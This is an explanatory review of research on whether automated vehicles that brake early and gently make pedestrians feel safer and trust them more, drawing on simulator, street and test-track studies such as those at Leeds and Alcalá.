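# Does early slowing by automated vehicles make pedestrians and cyclists feel safer and trust them more?

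## What early slowing is, and how feeling safe differs from being safe

An automated vehicle drives itself, with no human steering or braking when it encounters a pedestrian or cyclist. Like any other vehicle, it has to give way to them, often at places where no traffic light settles who goes first. For example, a person stands at the kerb of a crossing without lights as a car approaches at 50 km/h with nobody in the driver's seat. The car is going to stop, but the person does not know that yet and has a few seconds to work it out.

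Pedestrians and human drivers usually negotiate who goes first through eye contact, facial expressions and hand waves, according to *Pedestrian Trust in Automated Vehicles* (Jayaraman, Creech and colleagues, 2019). When the driver's seat is empty, people have only the car's movement to go on. Researchers call what people can read from that movement implicit communication. A car that slows well before a crossing will probably stop there, but one that holds its speed will either drive on or brake late, and for a while people at the kerb can't tell which.

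Programmers can choose how an automated vehicle stops. In proactive deceleration, the vehicle starts slowing well before it would have to brake to avoid a conflict, so it can slow gently. In late braking, it holds its speed until it is close to the crossing, then brakes harder to stop at the same point. The vehicle yields in both cases. Researchers want to know which method makes people feel safer and trust the vehicle more, and whether the people who feel safer are actually safer.

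Lights, symbols or text on the outside of the vehicle can also replace the driver's signals. Research papers call such a display an eHMI. Tran, Dey and Tomitsch (2026) reviewed 620 publications on the subject in *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles* and found mostly light strips and screens, with some animated eyes, sounds and projected zebra crossings. Companies have used displays more sparingly. Waymo has shown symbols on a roof dome, while Baidu Apollo and Pony.ai rely mainly on motion. Researchers still disagree about whether vehicles need displays at all. In favour of displays, participants in the experiment in *Uncertainty on Display* (2025) trusted the vehicle more and felt safer when it showed its level of confidence in an explicit message than when it conveyed this through motion alone, probably because irregular slowing was hard to interpret.

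Braking still matters because pedestrians go mainly by how a vehicle moves, according to the evidence Tran and colleagues collected. Lee and Domeyer come to the same view after a decade of research in *Editorial to the Special Issue on Road User Interactions*. They also cite guidance from the standards body ISO that a vehicle's display, if it has one, must not contradict the vehicle's motion, so the motion has to make sense with or without a display.

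### The arithmetic of stopping

Suppose a vehicle brakes at a constant rate from speed v to a standstill. It needs v/a seconds to do so, and its average speed on the way is v/2. Multiplying the two gives the stopping distance, d = v²/(2a), which rearranges to

a = v²/(2d)

Here a is the deceleration rate in metres per second squared (m/s²), v is the speed in metres per second when braking begins, and d is the distance in metres the vehicle travels from then until it stops. The braking onset is the point where the vehicle starts to slow, given as a distance or a time before the crossing.

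In *Occlusion-induced risk and interventions in pedestrian-autonomous truck interactions on multi-lane roads*, for example, Ye, Che and colleagues (2026) describe a virtual reality experiment in which vehicles approached at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) and began to brake 23 m from the pedestrian. A car that used the full 23 m to stop would need to decelerate at 4.2 m/s². Starting to brake at 46 m would halve that.

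| Distance from braking onset to stop | Deceleration rate | Time from onset to stop | Speed 20 m before the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 m | 2.1 m/s² | 6.6 s | 33 km/h |
| 23 m | 4.2 m/s² | 3.3 s | 47 km/h |

Slowing at more than about 3 m/s² typically counts as severe evasive action, according to Orfanou, Vlahogianni and Yannis's review of safety indicators, *Assessing Traffic Safety of Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction at Intersections, Mid-Block Crossings and Jaywalking*. The two cars fall on either side of that level. Speed matters even more than distance, because the formula squares speed. A car travelling at 30 km/h would need to brake at only 1.5 m/s² to stop within the same 23 m.

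The formula also implies that if the approach speed and stopping point stay the same and braking is constant, an earlier onset always means gentler braking, so an experimenter cannot change one without changing the other. As the last column of the table shows, the early braker is also slower at every point of its approach until it stops, and pedestrians sometimes take low speed by itself for yielding. A participant who prefers the early car may like the early notice, the gentleness or the lower speed, and the rating will be the same in each case. A reported preference for early braking is therefore just as much a preference for gentle braking, unless the study's design separated the two.

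A car can brake both early and hard in two ways. It can stop farther back, so that a car travelling at 50 km/h that starts braking at 46 m and slows at 4.2 m/s² stops 23 m short of its usual place. Or it can vary how hard it brakes. The experiment in *Interaction between pedestrians and automated vehicles* compared an even deceleration with one that was strong and then smooth, and another that was smooth and then strong. For example, the 50 km/h car could brake at 4 m/s² for its first 21 m, which slows it to 18 km/h, and then at 0.5 m/s² for the remaining 25 m. It would start braking at the same point as the early-braking car, and its peak deceleration would be almost as high as the late-braking car's.

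### What "proactive" can mean

Papers and engineers use "proactive", or the close relative "defensive", for behaviours that have little in common except a lower speed.

The case described so far is a car yielding early to a visible person, who can watch it slow and draw a conclusion from that.

Slowing as a precaution is different because it happens before anyone is visible. The car slows beside a parked van or a bus at a stop in case someone steps out. Anyone who does may not have seen the car slow, so the slowing is unlikely to have made them feel safer, but they are safer because a slower car needs less room to stop.

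Some vehicles, including many automated shuttles, drive slowly throughout. A constant low speed involves no deceleration, so a person at the kerb has no change of speed to interpret, but it does make stopping easy. Braking at 4.2 m/s² from 15 km/h takes about 2 m, whereas the car at 50 km/h needed 23 m.

Experiments can change both how early a vehicle reacts and how much it slows. The "defensive" vehicle that Jayaraman and colleagues built began to react 50 m from the pedestrian, compared with 30 m for their "normal" one. It also slowed to 4 m/s for someone waiting at the kerb, while the normal one slowed to 7 m/s. If people trust such a vehicle more, the reason could be the earlier reaction or the lower speed.

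### Perceived safety, trust and measured safety

Perceived safety is how safe a person says they feel in an encounter. Researchers usually ask people to rate it right afterwards, on a scale of, say, 1 to 7. Each rating covers one approach by one vehicle.

Trust is broader than that. Jayaraman and colleagues follow Lee and See in defining it as the attitude that the vehicle will help a person reach their goal, here crossing the street, when they are uncertain and vulnerable. Their questionnaire adapts a general scale of trust in automation and includes questions about the vehicle's competence, predictability and dependability. Other teams use different questionnaires. Tran, Parker and Tomitsch (2024), in *A Review of Virtual Reality Studies on Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction*, examined 31 experiments, of which 12 assessed perceived safety and 8 assessed trust, and found no consensus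 on how to measure trust. A trust score of 5.5 in one paper and 4.9 in another may therefore give no indication of which vehicle people trusted more.

Someone may feel perfectly safe walking in front of a car they distrust, because it has already stopped. But trust and feeling safe are still connected, as the survey analysis in *Wait or cross?* (2026) suggests. It examined how pedestrians chose gaps in front of platoons (convoys) of automated trucks. People with more trust in the trucks' safety accepted shorter gaps, and perceived risk explained all of the statistical link. They saw less danger, so they left themselves less time. This is a good reason not to count a high rating as a safety result, since whatever makes people feel safer may also lead them to leave a smaller safety margin.

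Many researchers ask people for ratings and also record whether they cross, how soon, how fast and how short a gap they accept. Crossing decisions are in one way firmer evidence than ratings, but they don't measure trust directly. Jayaraman and colleagues note that trust is an attitude, while crossing is an action that workload and circumstances also affect. Someone may step out early because they are confident or because they are late for work. Studies also define crossing time differently. Tran, Parker and Tomitsch found one study that timed the crossing from the moment the vehicle began to brake and another that timed it from the pedestrian's first movement. Crossing decisions also don't show whether enough room remained, so Ye and colleagues calculate safety margins separately.

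Those margins belong to measured safety, which is judged from physical quantities or crash records rather than from what people say. Crash records are the most direct source, but they are sparse because crashes are rare and many go unreported. The review *In search of surrogate safety indicators for vulnerable road users* describes this problem as particularly bad for pedestrians and cyclists. An automated fleet could brake late for a long time before any difference appeared in crash records.

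So researchers study near misses, mostly with two measures. Time to collision is the number of seconds until the vehicle would reach the person if it kept its present speed. In the simplest case, it is the distance between them divided by the vehicle's speed. Post-encroachment time is the time between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it, so it shows how narrowly they missed each other. Small values of either measure mean danger. A time to collision below 1.5 seconds is a common threshold for a serious conflict, but Orfanou and colleagues found no consistent cut-off across studies.

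There is decent evidence that these numbers reflect actual crash risk. *In search of surrogate safety indicators for vulnerable road users* covers five attempts to check time to collision against crashes, and all five found a strong correlation. But across all the indicators it examined, only one validation study had focused on pedestrians and none on cyclists. It also found no validation studies of measures based on deceleration, which is a problem here because early and late braking differ in deceleration.

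People's sense of danger partly matches measured danger. *Perceived Time To Collision as Public Space Users’ Discomfort Metric* (2024) recounts work from 1972 in which Hayward asked trained observers to judge the danger in video recordings of traffic events. The lowest time to collision in each event predicted most of their judgements, but the observers were watching traffic rather than preparing to cross it.

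### Where time to collision misleads

Time to collision is calculated as if speed stays constant, so it is inaccurate for a braking vehicle. The error is largest in the last few metres.

The early braker slows from 50 km/h to a stop over 46 m. If a person is in its path 2 m beyond the stopping point, the car is still moving at about 10 km/h when it is 4 m from them, so the time to collision is 1.4 seconds. The common threshold classes this as a serious conflict, though the car is braking gently and will stop where it should. After that, time to collision rises again, because distance divided by speed grows without limit as the speed falls towards zero. The formula in *How Does the Driver’s Perception Reaction Time Affect the Performances* sets it to infinity when the distance is not shrinking. A car creeping at walking pace or less, an arm's length from someone's legs, can therefore score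 better than one that is 20 m away and well under control, because the measure does not account for the risk that the creeping car will accelerate.

Orfanou and colleagues consider distance measures particularly useful for slow encounters like these. Post-encroachment time doesn't solve the problem, because it can make late braking look safe. If a car brakes hard in front of a pedestrian and the startled pedestrian waits a few seconds before walking on, the measured time gap is long, so the encounter counts as safe.

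### How researchers stage the encounter

The cheapest method is to show people videos of an approaching vehicle and ask when they would cross, or how safe they would feel. Every participant sees exactly the same braking, and large samples are easy to get. But participants make these judgements sitting down, with no risk of being hit and no need to walk.

Virtual reality also lets participants walk, or at least feel that they are standing at a kerb. The computer controls the braking to the metre and records everyone's position, so one experiment can measure ratings, crossing decisions and times to collision. It can also simulate near misses that an ethics board would not allow on a street. However, Tran, Parker and Tomitsch cite studies in which participants took more risks because nothing could hurt them, overestimated vehicle speeds, and accepted less time before the vehicle's arrival. Of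 the 31 experiments in their review, 29 also involved only one pedestrian and one vehicle, whereas real roads are usually busier.

Researchers can use a test track to check whether people perceive real braking the way they perceive simulated braking, because the car has real weight and noise and its nose dips when it brakes. But a track is a poor way to learn how people cross the road in everyday life. Participants know that they are in a test and that the organisers don't intend the car to hit them, and for safety, researchers often have them signal a decision instead of stepping out.

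In a hidden-driver study (papers call this Wizard of Oz), a concealed human drives what looks like an automated vehicle on ordinary streets. The great advantage of this method is that road users may not know they are in an experiment, but they may also not notice that the vehicle looks automated. Lee and Domeyer report one such study in which only 18.7% of road users correctly identified the vehicle as automated, and another in which 30% of cyclists noticed that no driver was visible, rising to 98% once the experimenters prompted them. Unprompted cyclists who felt safe may therefore have been rating what they took to be an ordinary car. A human driver also can't repeat a braking curve as exactly as a computer can.

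A study's method seems to affect its results. Tran, Dey and Tomitsch note that in research on external displays, virtual reality studies tend to give clear, positive results, while studies with physical prototypes and hidden drivers give mixed ones. The same may be true of research on braking.

Real traffic with real automated vehicles is the only setting that can eventually produce crash records, but it gives researchers the least control. A vehicle often brakes late because the person appeared late, so hard and gentle stops happen in different situations. Researchers who simply compared the two would mistake dangers that existed before the braking for effects of it. Cameras can record distances and speeds, but researchers have to stop passers-by and ask how safe they felt.

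## The Leeds simulator study: do pedestrians notice early braking?

Early braking can only reassure people who notice it. *Deceleration parameters as implicit communication signals for pedestrians’ crossing decisions* (Tian, Tzigieras and colleagues, 2023) tested whether pedestrians do, using a simulator at the University of Leeds that people can walk around in. The researchers recorded when participants crossed in front of an approaching car and, separately, whether participants thought it was stopping. The researchers knew of no earlier study that had collected both measures for the same vehicle approaches.

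### The approaches and the two tasks

Thirty adults aged 20 to 67 took part, with an average age of about 31. The simulator projects a street onto three glass walls and the floor and adjusts the picture as the person's head moves. Participants stood about half a metre from a one-lane road that was 4.2 m wide and had no crossing markings. A blue car with nobody at the wheel came from their right.

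The car approached at 25, 40 or 55 km/h and was either 3 or 6 seconds away when it appeared. In a third of the approaches, it braked evenly as soon as it appeared. In another third, it held its speed for 1.5 seconds (3.4 seconds in the 6-second approaches) and then braked harder. In the rest, it drove past at constant speed. Whenever it braked, it stopped 2.5 m from the participant.

| Approach speed | Time to collision at the start | Distance at the start | Early braking | Late braking |
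|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 km/h | 3 s | 20.8 m | 1.32 m/s² | 3.05 m/s² |
| 40 km/h | 3 s | 33.2 m | 2.00 m/s² | 4.36 m/s² |
| 55 km/h | 3 s | 45.7 m | 2.69 m/s² | 5.72 m/s² |
| 25 km/h | 6 s | 41.6 m | 0.62 m/s² | 1.55 m/s² |
| 40 km/h | 6 s | 66.6 m | 0.96 m/s² | 2.34 m/s² |
| 55 km/h | 6 s | 91.6 m | 1.31 m/s² | 3.14 m/s² |

"Early" and "late" are relative here. The late braker in the last row started to slow about 40 m away, nearly twice as far out as the early braker in the first row. So the study compares two ways of braking on the same approach, and it can't show at what distance braking starts to count as early. It also can't separate the effects of early braking from those of gentle braking.

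In the first task, participants could choose whether to cross and were told to "walk naturally as you would do in everyday life". A white panel hid the road until they turned their heads, which started the traffic, so they couldn't judge the car in advance. Each person experienced all 18 combinations twice, making 1,080 trials in total. The team recorded how far away the car was when the person started to cross.

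After a ten-minute break, participants stood still and watched clips of the same approaches. The team cut each approach at four points. The first clip showed little or no sign of braking, and the fourth ran to the end. After each clip, the street disappeared and participants had to say whether the car was stopping for them or keeping its speed and passing. They also rated how sure they were, but the paper does not cover those ratings.

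The researchers did not ask participants how safe or comfortable they felt or whether they trusted the car, so the experiment shows only whether participants noticed the car yielding and acted on it. The team also deliberately did not tell participants that the car was automated, according to *Cognitive Mechanisms of Behaviour Estimation* (Tzigieras, 2025), a doctoral thesis that reanalyses the data.

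### Tau-dot: what braking looks like from the kerb

The team needed to measure how much evidence of braking each clip contained. Deceleration in m/s² is a poor measure because people at the kerb may not work out speeds and distances. The image of the car that reaches their eyes grows as the car gets closer.

Suppose a car of width w is z metres away and approaching at speed v. It takes up an angle of about w/z in the person's field of view, provided it isn't very close. That angle grows at a rate of about wv/z². Tau is the angle divided by its rate of growth:

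tau = (w/z) ÷ (wv/z²) = z/v

The width cancels, leaving the time to collision, so in principle a person could work out that time from the image alone, without knowing the car's size, distance or speed.

Tau-dot is the rate at which tau changes. If the car slows at a deceleration rate a, then

tau-dot = za/v² − 1

At constant speed, a is zero and tau-dot is −1, since every second that passes brings the collision one second closer. Braking raises tau-dot. The car needs v²/(2a) metres to stop, so it will stop in time if that distance is no more than z. Rearranging gives za/v² ≥ ½, or tau-dot ≥ −0.5. If the car keeps braking at the same rate, it will stop right at the person when tau-dot is exactly −0.5 and short of them when it is higher. Between −1 and −0.5, the car is slowing, but not enough to stop in time.

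The late braker in the last row of the table is travelling at 55 km/h (15.3 m/s) and is 39.6 m away when it begins to brake at 3.14 m/s². za/v² is then 0.53, so tau-dot jumps from −1 to −0.47 and the car will stop in time. If it braked at only 2 m/s², tau-dot would be −0.66 and the car would need about 58 m to stop, which is more than the 39.6 m available.

The next table follows that car to its stopping point, alongside the one that made the same approach but braked early.

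| Distance from the person | Tau-dot, both cars | Speed, late braking | Speed, early braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39.6 m | −0.47 | 55 km/h | 35 km/h |
| 20 m | −0.43 | 38 km/h | 24 km/h |
| 10 m | −0.33 | 25 km/h | 16 km/h |
| 5 m | 0 | 14 km/h | 9 km/h |
| 3 m | 2 | 6 km/h | 4 km/h |

Once both cars are braking, tau-dot is the same for both at any given distance. If a car brakes evenly to a stop s metres short of someone, its speed at distance z from them is given by v² = 2a(z − s), so the deceleration rate a cancels out of the formula for tau-dot and leaves only the distances. Tian and colleagues could therefore compare early and late braking in clips with nearly equal tau-dot. The table also shows that the cue is faint until the last few metres, with tau-dot barely changing between 39.6 m and 20 m.

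Researchers disagree about whether people use tau at all. Participants said "stopping" more often as tau-dot rose, but Tian and colleagues warn against concluding that tau-dot is the main or only cue people use.

### Two ways of deciding when to cross

Every participant crossed in front of the cars that braked. In the 6-second approaches, they either set off soon after the car appeared or waited until it had stopped or nearly stopped. The review *Social Interaction-Aware Dynamical Models and Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) describes this two-peaked pattern in crossing times as typical when vehicles yield. When the car was only 3 seconds away, almost nobody tried to cross early.

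With a 6-second gap, the car's braking made no statistically significant difference to how often people set off early. They did so in 118 of 180 trials when the car braked early, 108 when it braked late and 105 when it didn't brake at all. Tian and colleagues infer that these people were judging the gap and went if it looked big enough, whatever the car was doing.

They also went early more often in front of faster cars, in 125 of 180 trials at 55 km/h compared with 94 at 25 km/h. They may have preferred the longer distance, since a car 6 seconds away is 92 m off at 55 km/h but only 42 m off at 25 km/h. In *Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making*, Wang, Srinivasan and colleagues (2024) gave a simulated pedestrian blurred, human-like vision and let it learn by trial and error when to cross. It developed the same preference for gaps in front of faster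 cars, so the habit may be a sensible way of coping with being unable to see speed and distance clearly.

Early braking increased measured safety for people who crossed early, even though it didn't change what they did and they may not have noticed it. Tian and colleagues calculated how much time each person had to spare after clearing the car's path. Early crossers had about 0.9 seconds more when the car braked early than when it held its speed. Late braking gave them almost no extra time, because the car was still travelling at full speed when they set off.

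People who didn't cross at the first chance tended to wait for a late-braking car to stop completely. When the car braked early, more of them set off while it was still moving. The difference was reliable but small, with the car on average about 0.8 m farther away when they started if it had braked early. A slower approach therefore encouraged this group to go sooner, the opposite of its effect on the early crossers.

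Tian and colleagues regard these earlier crossings as good for safety, but the data can't support that conclusion. Someone who steps out in front of a car that is still moving probably believes it will stop, and is safe only if it does. The calculated margins don't show whether crossing earlier is safer either, because they became enormous for people who waited for a full stop, which made late braking look safer.

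### Recognising that the car will yield

In the clips, participants recognised yielding more often when the car braked early. This was true even when the early and late clips had similar values of tau-dot, so that momentary cue can't fully explain the difference.

Tian and colleagues think that people add up evidence over time and that early braking gives them more of it. In the approach that began at 55 km/h and 6 seconds away, the early-braking car had been slowing for 7.3 seconds by the time it was 15 m from the person, compared with 2 seconds for the late-braking car. This explanation is plausible, but the early-braking car was also slower at that point, travelling at about 21 km/h rather than 32 km/h. If people take low speed itself as a sign of yielding, that could produce some or all of the advantage, and the experiment has no condition that would separate the two explanations.

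Gentle braking also appears to be hard to see. Trommler, Ackermann and Krems (2021), in *A drift-diffusion model to explain vehicle deceleration detection of vulnerable road users*, showed 62 people online videos of cars approaching at 20 or 40 km/h. The cars held their speed, braked gently at 1.5 m/s² or braked hard at 3.5 m/s², and participants pressed a button as soon as they had decided whether the car was slowing. At 40 km/h they often missed the gentle braking. The team also fitted a model of how evidence builds up towards a decision, and in this condition the evidence tended to build towards the wrong answer, that the car was not slowing.

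Four of the six early brakers in Leeds slowed even more gently than that, yet people recognised them better than the late ones. The most likely reason is that people had enough time to notice the braking. The Leeds participants had to watch each clip to its end, and for the early brakers from 6 seconds away even the first clip lasted about 4 seconds, whereas the online participants answered when they felt ready. Gentle braking seems hard to notice at first and easier once it has gone on for a while, which is only possible if the vehicle starts braking early.

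The Leeds result may be compatible with earlier video experiments by Ackermann and colleagues (2019), although the two seem to conflict. As Trommler and colleagues summarise those experiments, people watching a car at 20 km/h reacted faster when it braked harder and later. But reaction time was measured from the start of braking. A late-braking car is close and easy to see, so people may need less time to notice its braking and still find out later in the encounter that it is going to stop.

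### Slow cars that are not going to stop

The most worrying result is that most participants initially thought cars that never braked were stopping for them. When a car approached at a constant 25 km/h from 6 seconds away, nearly 90% made this mistake after the first clip, which lasted only 1.4 seconds. From 3 seconds away, about 65% did so after a 1-second clip. As participants saw more of the approach, they increasingly realised that the car was not slowing.

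The late-braking clips show a similar result. About 94% of participants said "stopping" after the first clip of the car that approached at 25 km/h from 6 seconds away, although that clip ended before the car began to brake. They were right that it would stop, but they could not have known this from its movement. Their apparent skill at recognising when slow cars are yielding therefore came partly from assuming that slow cars yield.

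The 90% figure itself probably doesn't apply to real streets. Participants had to choose between "stopping" and "passing" even when they had no idea. They had also just done a crossing task in which the car stopped in two trials out of three, so they had some reason to expect a stop. Tzigieras ran a second experiment with 30 new people and fewer clips of braking cars. People were slightly less inclined to expect a stop in the approaches he repeated.

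The effect of speed is much harder to attribute to the choice of answers or to participants' experience of stopping cars, because both were the same at every speed. It appeared again in Tzigieras's second experiment, at 20, 40 and 60 km/h. Trommler and colleagues, at a different university, also found that people were worse at recognising constant speed at 20 km/h than at 40. Wang, Ebel and colleagues (2026) treat the effect as established in *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations*, where they include it among ten behaviours that a realistic simulated pedestrian should reproduce.

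Tau-dot can't explain why people expect slow cars to stop more than fast ones, since its value is −1 for every car at constant speed. When Tzigieras built a model of people's judgements from tau-dot alone, it predicted the same belief for all six constant-speed approaches. Its predictions improved greatly when he added what people might expect of a sensible driver, who weighs progress against comfort and politeness. A slow car can stop gently and loses little by doing so, so even before they see it brake, people expect it to stop.

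In the simulator, this mistake did not lead people into danger. When the car travelling at a constant 25 km/h was 3 seconds away, about 65% thought it was yielding, but hardly anyone stepped out in front of it. When it was 6 seconds away, people crossed early in 32 of 60 trials, compared with 37 for the car at 55 km/h, even though they were less likely to think the faster car was stopping. Nobody who passed up the first chance to cross later walked out in front of a car at constant speed. Early on, people relied on the gap, and later they had watched the car long enough to see that it wasn't slowing.

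But the participants were attentive and had only one car to watch. A pedestrian who glances once and steps out gets only a first impression, like those the short clips tested. Someone who waits for a slow vehicle to stop may also miss a usable gap, and then be at the kerb or a step beyond it when the vehicle keeps coming. Low speed gives the vehicle more room to stop if that happens, but it also makes people more likely to think wrongly that the vehicle is stopping.

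Slowing early can mislead people in the same way if the vehicle then doesn't stop. Tzigieras included a car that braked at the start of its approach, slowed to half its speed and then drove past. After the first clip, people were about as convinced that this car was yielding as they were with a car that was braking to a stop. They became less convinced only in the later clips, after the slowing had ended.

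Tian and colleagues advise developers to make automated vehicles brake early when they yield and to avoid approaching pedestrians at a steady low speed. A vehicle that slows to 20 km/h to pass a parked van, in case someone steps out, can't easily follow the second recommendation. It needs the low speed, so it would have to show in some other way that it isn't yielding. Tian and colleagues suggest an external display for such cases, and Tzigieras suggests making real yielding more distinct, for instance with a clearer start to the braking.

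## The Alcalá crosswalk study: gentle and late braking by a real automated car

The Leeds study recorded when participants would cross but did not ask how safe they felt or whether they trusted the car. Izquierdo, Alonso and colleagues questioned 32 people who had just crossed a real street in front of a car that was driving itself (*Pedestrian and Passenger Interaction with Autonomous Vehicles*, 2023). The car approached a zebra crossing at the University of Alcalá, near Madrid, at 30 km/h and began to brake either 40 m or 20 m before its stopping point. The team released the study as a preprint in 2023. The journal version, published in 2024, used stricter statistics, which weakened one of the main results.

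### The car and the opening run

The researchers used a production car that a computer could control. They programmed it to start braking a fixed distance before the crossing and to stop at the crossing even if nobody crossed, so the driving was automated but the stop was not a response to pedestrians. A backup driver sat behind the wheel, a supervisor sat in the back, and another participant rode in the front passenger seat. The researchers told pedestrians that the driver was there for legal reasons and would step in only to prevent imminent damage.

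In the gentle runs, the car slowed at 0.86 m/s² from 40 m away and took 9.6 seconds to stop. In the late runs, which the team called "aggressive", it slowed at 1.73 m/s² from 20 m away and took 4.8 seconds. Each participant crossed in front of the car in both kinds of run, once with a light strip on its front bumper switched off and once with it on. The strip was red while the car was cruising and turned green when it began to brake. Participants knew that green meant the car had detected something in its path and was acting accordingly, but they did not know that it would stop.

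Participants stood with their backs to the road until the car reached a set position, when a researcher told them to turn round and walk to the crossing. *Behavioural gap assessment of human-vehicle interaction in real and virtual reality-based scenarios* (Martín Serrano, Izquierdo and colleagues, 2024) describes the same set-up and reports that the car was about 40 m away at that point. Parked cars and plants hid the approaching car until the person had taken two or three steps.

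Before the four runs that the team compared, every participant watched the car drive over the crossing without stopping. They did not try to cross during this run. The researchers deliberately did not tell them that the car would stop in every later run, and the first run made it believable that it might not. Without that first run, people would have had little reason to hesitate, and their confidence might have been high however the car braked.

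One run is a weak reminder, though, and four stops in a row may have taught people that they could rely on the car. Because the order of the four runs was random, this should not have favoured either way of braking, but it may have reduced the differences between them. Participants also came in pairs and swapped roles, so half had already ridden in the car through a full set of runs before they crossed in front of it. The team found no consistent difference between these people and those who crossed first.

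### How confident people were that the car would yield

After each run, participants rated how confident they had been that the car would stop and yield to them, from 1 (no confidence) to 7 (total confidence). This rating is closer to trust than to perceived safety. The preprint lists how many people gave each answer, which is enough to calculate the averages.

| Braking | Light strip | Mean confidence | People with medium confidence or less |
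|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | Off | 5.25 | 10 of 32 |
| Late | Off | 4.69 | 17 of 32 |
| Gentle | On | 6.16 | 2 of 32 |
| Late | On | 5.31 | 8 of 32 |

Gentle braking scored higher than late braking whether the light was on or off, and the light raised confidence with both kinds of braking. All four differences were statistically significant in the preprint. But comparing four conditions in pairs requires six comparisons, and each additional comparison makes it more likely that at least one will look significant by chance. Izquierdo, Alonso and colleagues (2024) therefore applied a Bonferroni correction in the journal version, which sets a stricter threshold for each comparison. After the correction, the advantage of gentle braking with the light off was no longer significant, while the other three differences remained significant.

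The journal paper concludes that gentle braking does not increase confidence when there is no light. That goes too far, since average confidence was still more than half a point higher with gentle braking, and far fewer people had doubts. A sample of 32 may have been too small to confirm a difference of that size. Still, the evidence that gentle braking alone raises confidence is weaker than it seemed in 2023.

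Martín Serrano and colleagues asked 18 people directly how safe they had felt at the same crossing. On the real road, people felt safer when the car braked gently, whether the light was on or off. This adds a measure of perceived safety, but it doesn't independently confirm the main study, because the two studies' real-road data seem to overlap. The team also reports no correction for multiple comparisons.

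Participants in the main study also rated the braking itself. With the light off, 21 of the 32 called the late braking adequate, 11 called it somewhat aggressive, and nobody rated it worse than that. Fourteen called the gentle braking adequate, and 18 found it too conservative to some degree. Most participants therefore found even the late braking adequate, but they still tended to be more confident in the car that braked gently.

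### When people stepped into the lane

The team used video and the car's own records to work out how far away the car was and how fast it was going when each person entered its lane, and to calculate the time to collision. The papers report these results as charts and significance tests, without averages. In one run they describe, the pedestrian stepped into the lane when the car was 8 m away and travelling at 17 km/h, which gives a time to collision of 1.7 seconds.

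When the car braked gently, people entered the lane while it was farther away and moving faster, and the time to collision was longer. This was true with and without the light, and the differences in distance and time to collision remained significant after the correction. Izquierdo and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people decided to cross earlier.

But the distances can't show that by themselves. Suppose someone steps into the lane 5 seconds after the car passes the 40 m mark, no matter how it is braking. The gentle car is then about 9 m from its stopping point and the late one about 4 m, with both travelling at roughly 14 km/h, so the time to collision is about twice as long for the gentle car. Since participants turned round when the car was at a set position, some or all of the difference could have arisen this way.

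Martín Serrano and colleagues measured how long people took to decide to cross after they saw the car, which is a better guide here than distance. On the real road with the light off, they found no significant difference between gentle and late braking. With the light on, people decided sooner when the car braked gently. This matches the corrected confidence ratings, in which gentle braking had a clear advantage only when the light was on.

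Even if people didn't decide earlier, the extra distance is a gain in measured safety, as it was for the early crossers in Leeds.

### Where the ratings and the behaviour disagree

With late braking, the light raised average confidence from 4.69 to 5.31 but did not increase the car's distance when people entered the lane. With gentle braking, it increased both confidence and that distance. Izquierdo and colleagues conclude that when the car's movement seems risky, it influences the decision to cross more than the light does.

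That is plausible, but the timing of the light could also explain it. In the late runs, the strip stayed red until the car was 20 m away, or 2.4 seconds at 30 km/h. By then people may already have decided to wait. The light also never turned green before the car began braking. According to the journal paper, it changed as braking began, while Martín Serrano and colleagues report that it changed slightly later, after 30% of the braking distance. The experiment therefore can't show what effect an early light would have when a car brakes late.

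Hindsight may have affected the ratings too. Participants gave them after the car had stopped, when they knew the green light had been accurate. Someone could remember the light as reassuring even if it had not affected when they stepped out.

There is one sign that the light changed behaviour in the late runs. Time to collision at lane entry was shorter when the light was on. People may have left themselves a smaller margin because they trusted the light, or fewer of them may have waited until the car had almost stopped, when time to collision becomes very long. It is hard to tell which without the individual values.

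### What the street experiment can support

Participants also rated their general confidence in dealing with automated vehicles as a pedestrian, before and after the session. It rose for 24 of the 32, stayed the same for 7 and fell for 1. The average, calculated from the preprint's counts, rose from about 4.2 to 5.2 on a 7-point scale. That is a large change for a session of about 90 minutes, but it can't be attributed to gentle braking, because everyone had experienced both kinds of braking, the light and a ride in the car, and there was no comparison group. The most likely reason is that people had watched the car stop for them four times.

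As in Leeds, the car braked more gently when it braked earlier, so the study can't separate the effects of timing and force. The contrast between the gentle and late runs was also small. The "aggressive" rate of 1.73 m/s² is well below the roughly 3 m/s² that counts as severe evasive action, and close to the 1.5 m/s² that Trommler and colleagues used as their gentle condition. The results therefore compare mild braking with very mild braking. Harder braking might well have lowered confidence more, but the study didn't test it.

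The car also stopped in all four compared runs, so confidence was always justified, and the experiment can't show whether gentle braking helps people tell a car that will yield from one that won't. People who knew that a driver was ready to intervene may have felt safer than they would have in front of an empty car. The driver was there in every run, so this casts more doubt on the overall level of confidence than on the differences between conditions. The participants, who included university staff and the team's friends and relatives, may also have been more trusting than the general public.

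### Can a display make up for late braking?

In the Alcalá ratings, late braking with the light scored about the same as gentle braking without it (5.31 and 5.25). This suggests a display could make up for late braking, at least in how people feel.

Lau, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *From Visions to Reality*, came closer to testing this because their light could come on before the vehicle began to brake. They ran a hidden-driver study with 43 people on a test track at the German Aerospace Center in Braunschweig. A van with darkened windows approached at 30 km/h and stopped 7.5 m from the pedestrian's path. It began to brake either 27.5 m from the path, at 1.73 m/s², or 20 m from it, at 2.77 m/s². Their early braking was as hard as what the Alcalá team called aggressive.

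A band of cyan light below the windscreen was off, steadily lit to show that the van was automated, or pulsing to show that it was yielding. The pulsing always began at 27.5 m, so in the late-braking runs it started 0.9 seconds before the van braked. Participants practised with the light beforehand and were told to cross as soon as they recognised that the van was yielding. They rated trust and perceived safety from 1 to 7.

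| Braking | Light | Trust | Perceived safety while crossing | Start of crossing, measured from 27.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Off | 5.14 | 5.28 | 3.1 s |
| Late | Off | 5.00 | 5.14 | 2.8 s |
| Early | Pulsing | 5.84 | 6.21 | 2.0 s |
| Late | Pulsing | 5.23 | 5.81 | 2.0 s |

People rated early braking higher than late braking on trust and perceived safety when the pulsing light was on, but the ratings did not differ significantly when it was off. The corrected Alcalá results show the same pattern, with a different team, vehicle and country. Early braking may improve trust and perceived safety only when paired with a display, perhaps because gentle slowing is hard to see and the light helps people know what to look for. However, the differences without a light were in the expected direction in both studies, so early braking alone may have an effect too small for either study to detect.

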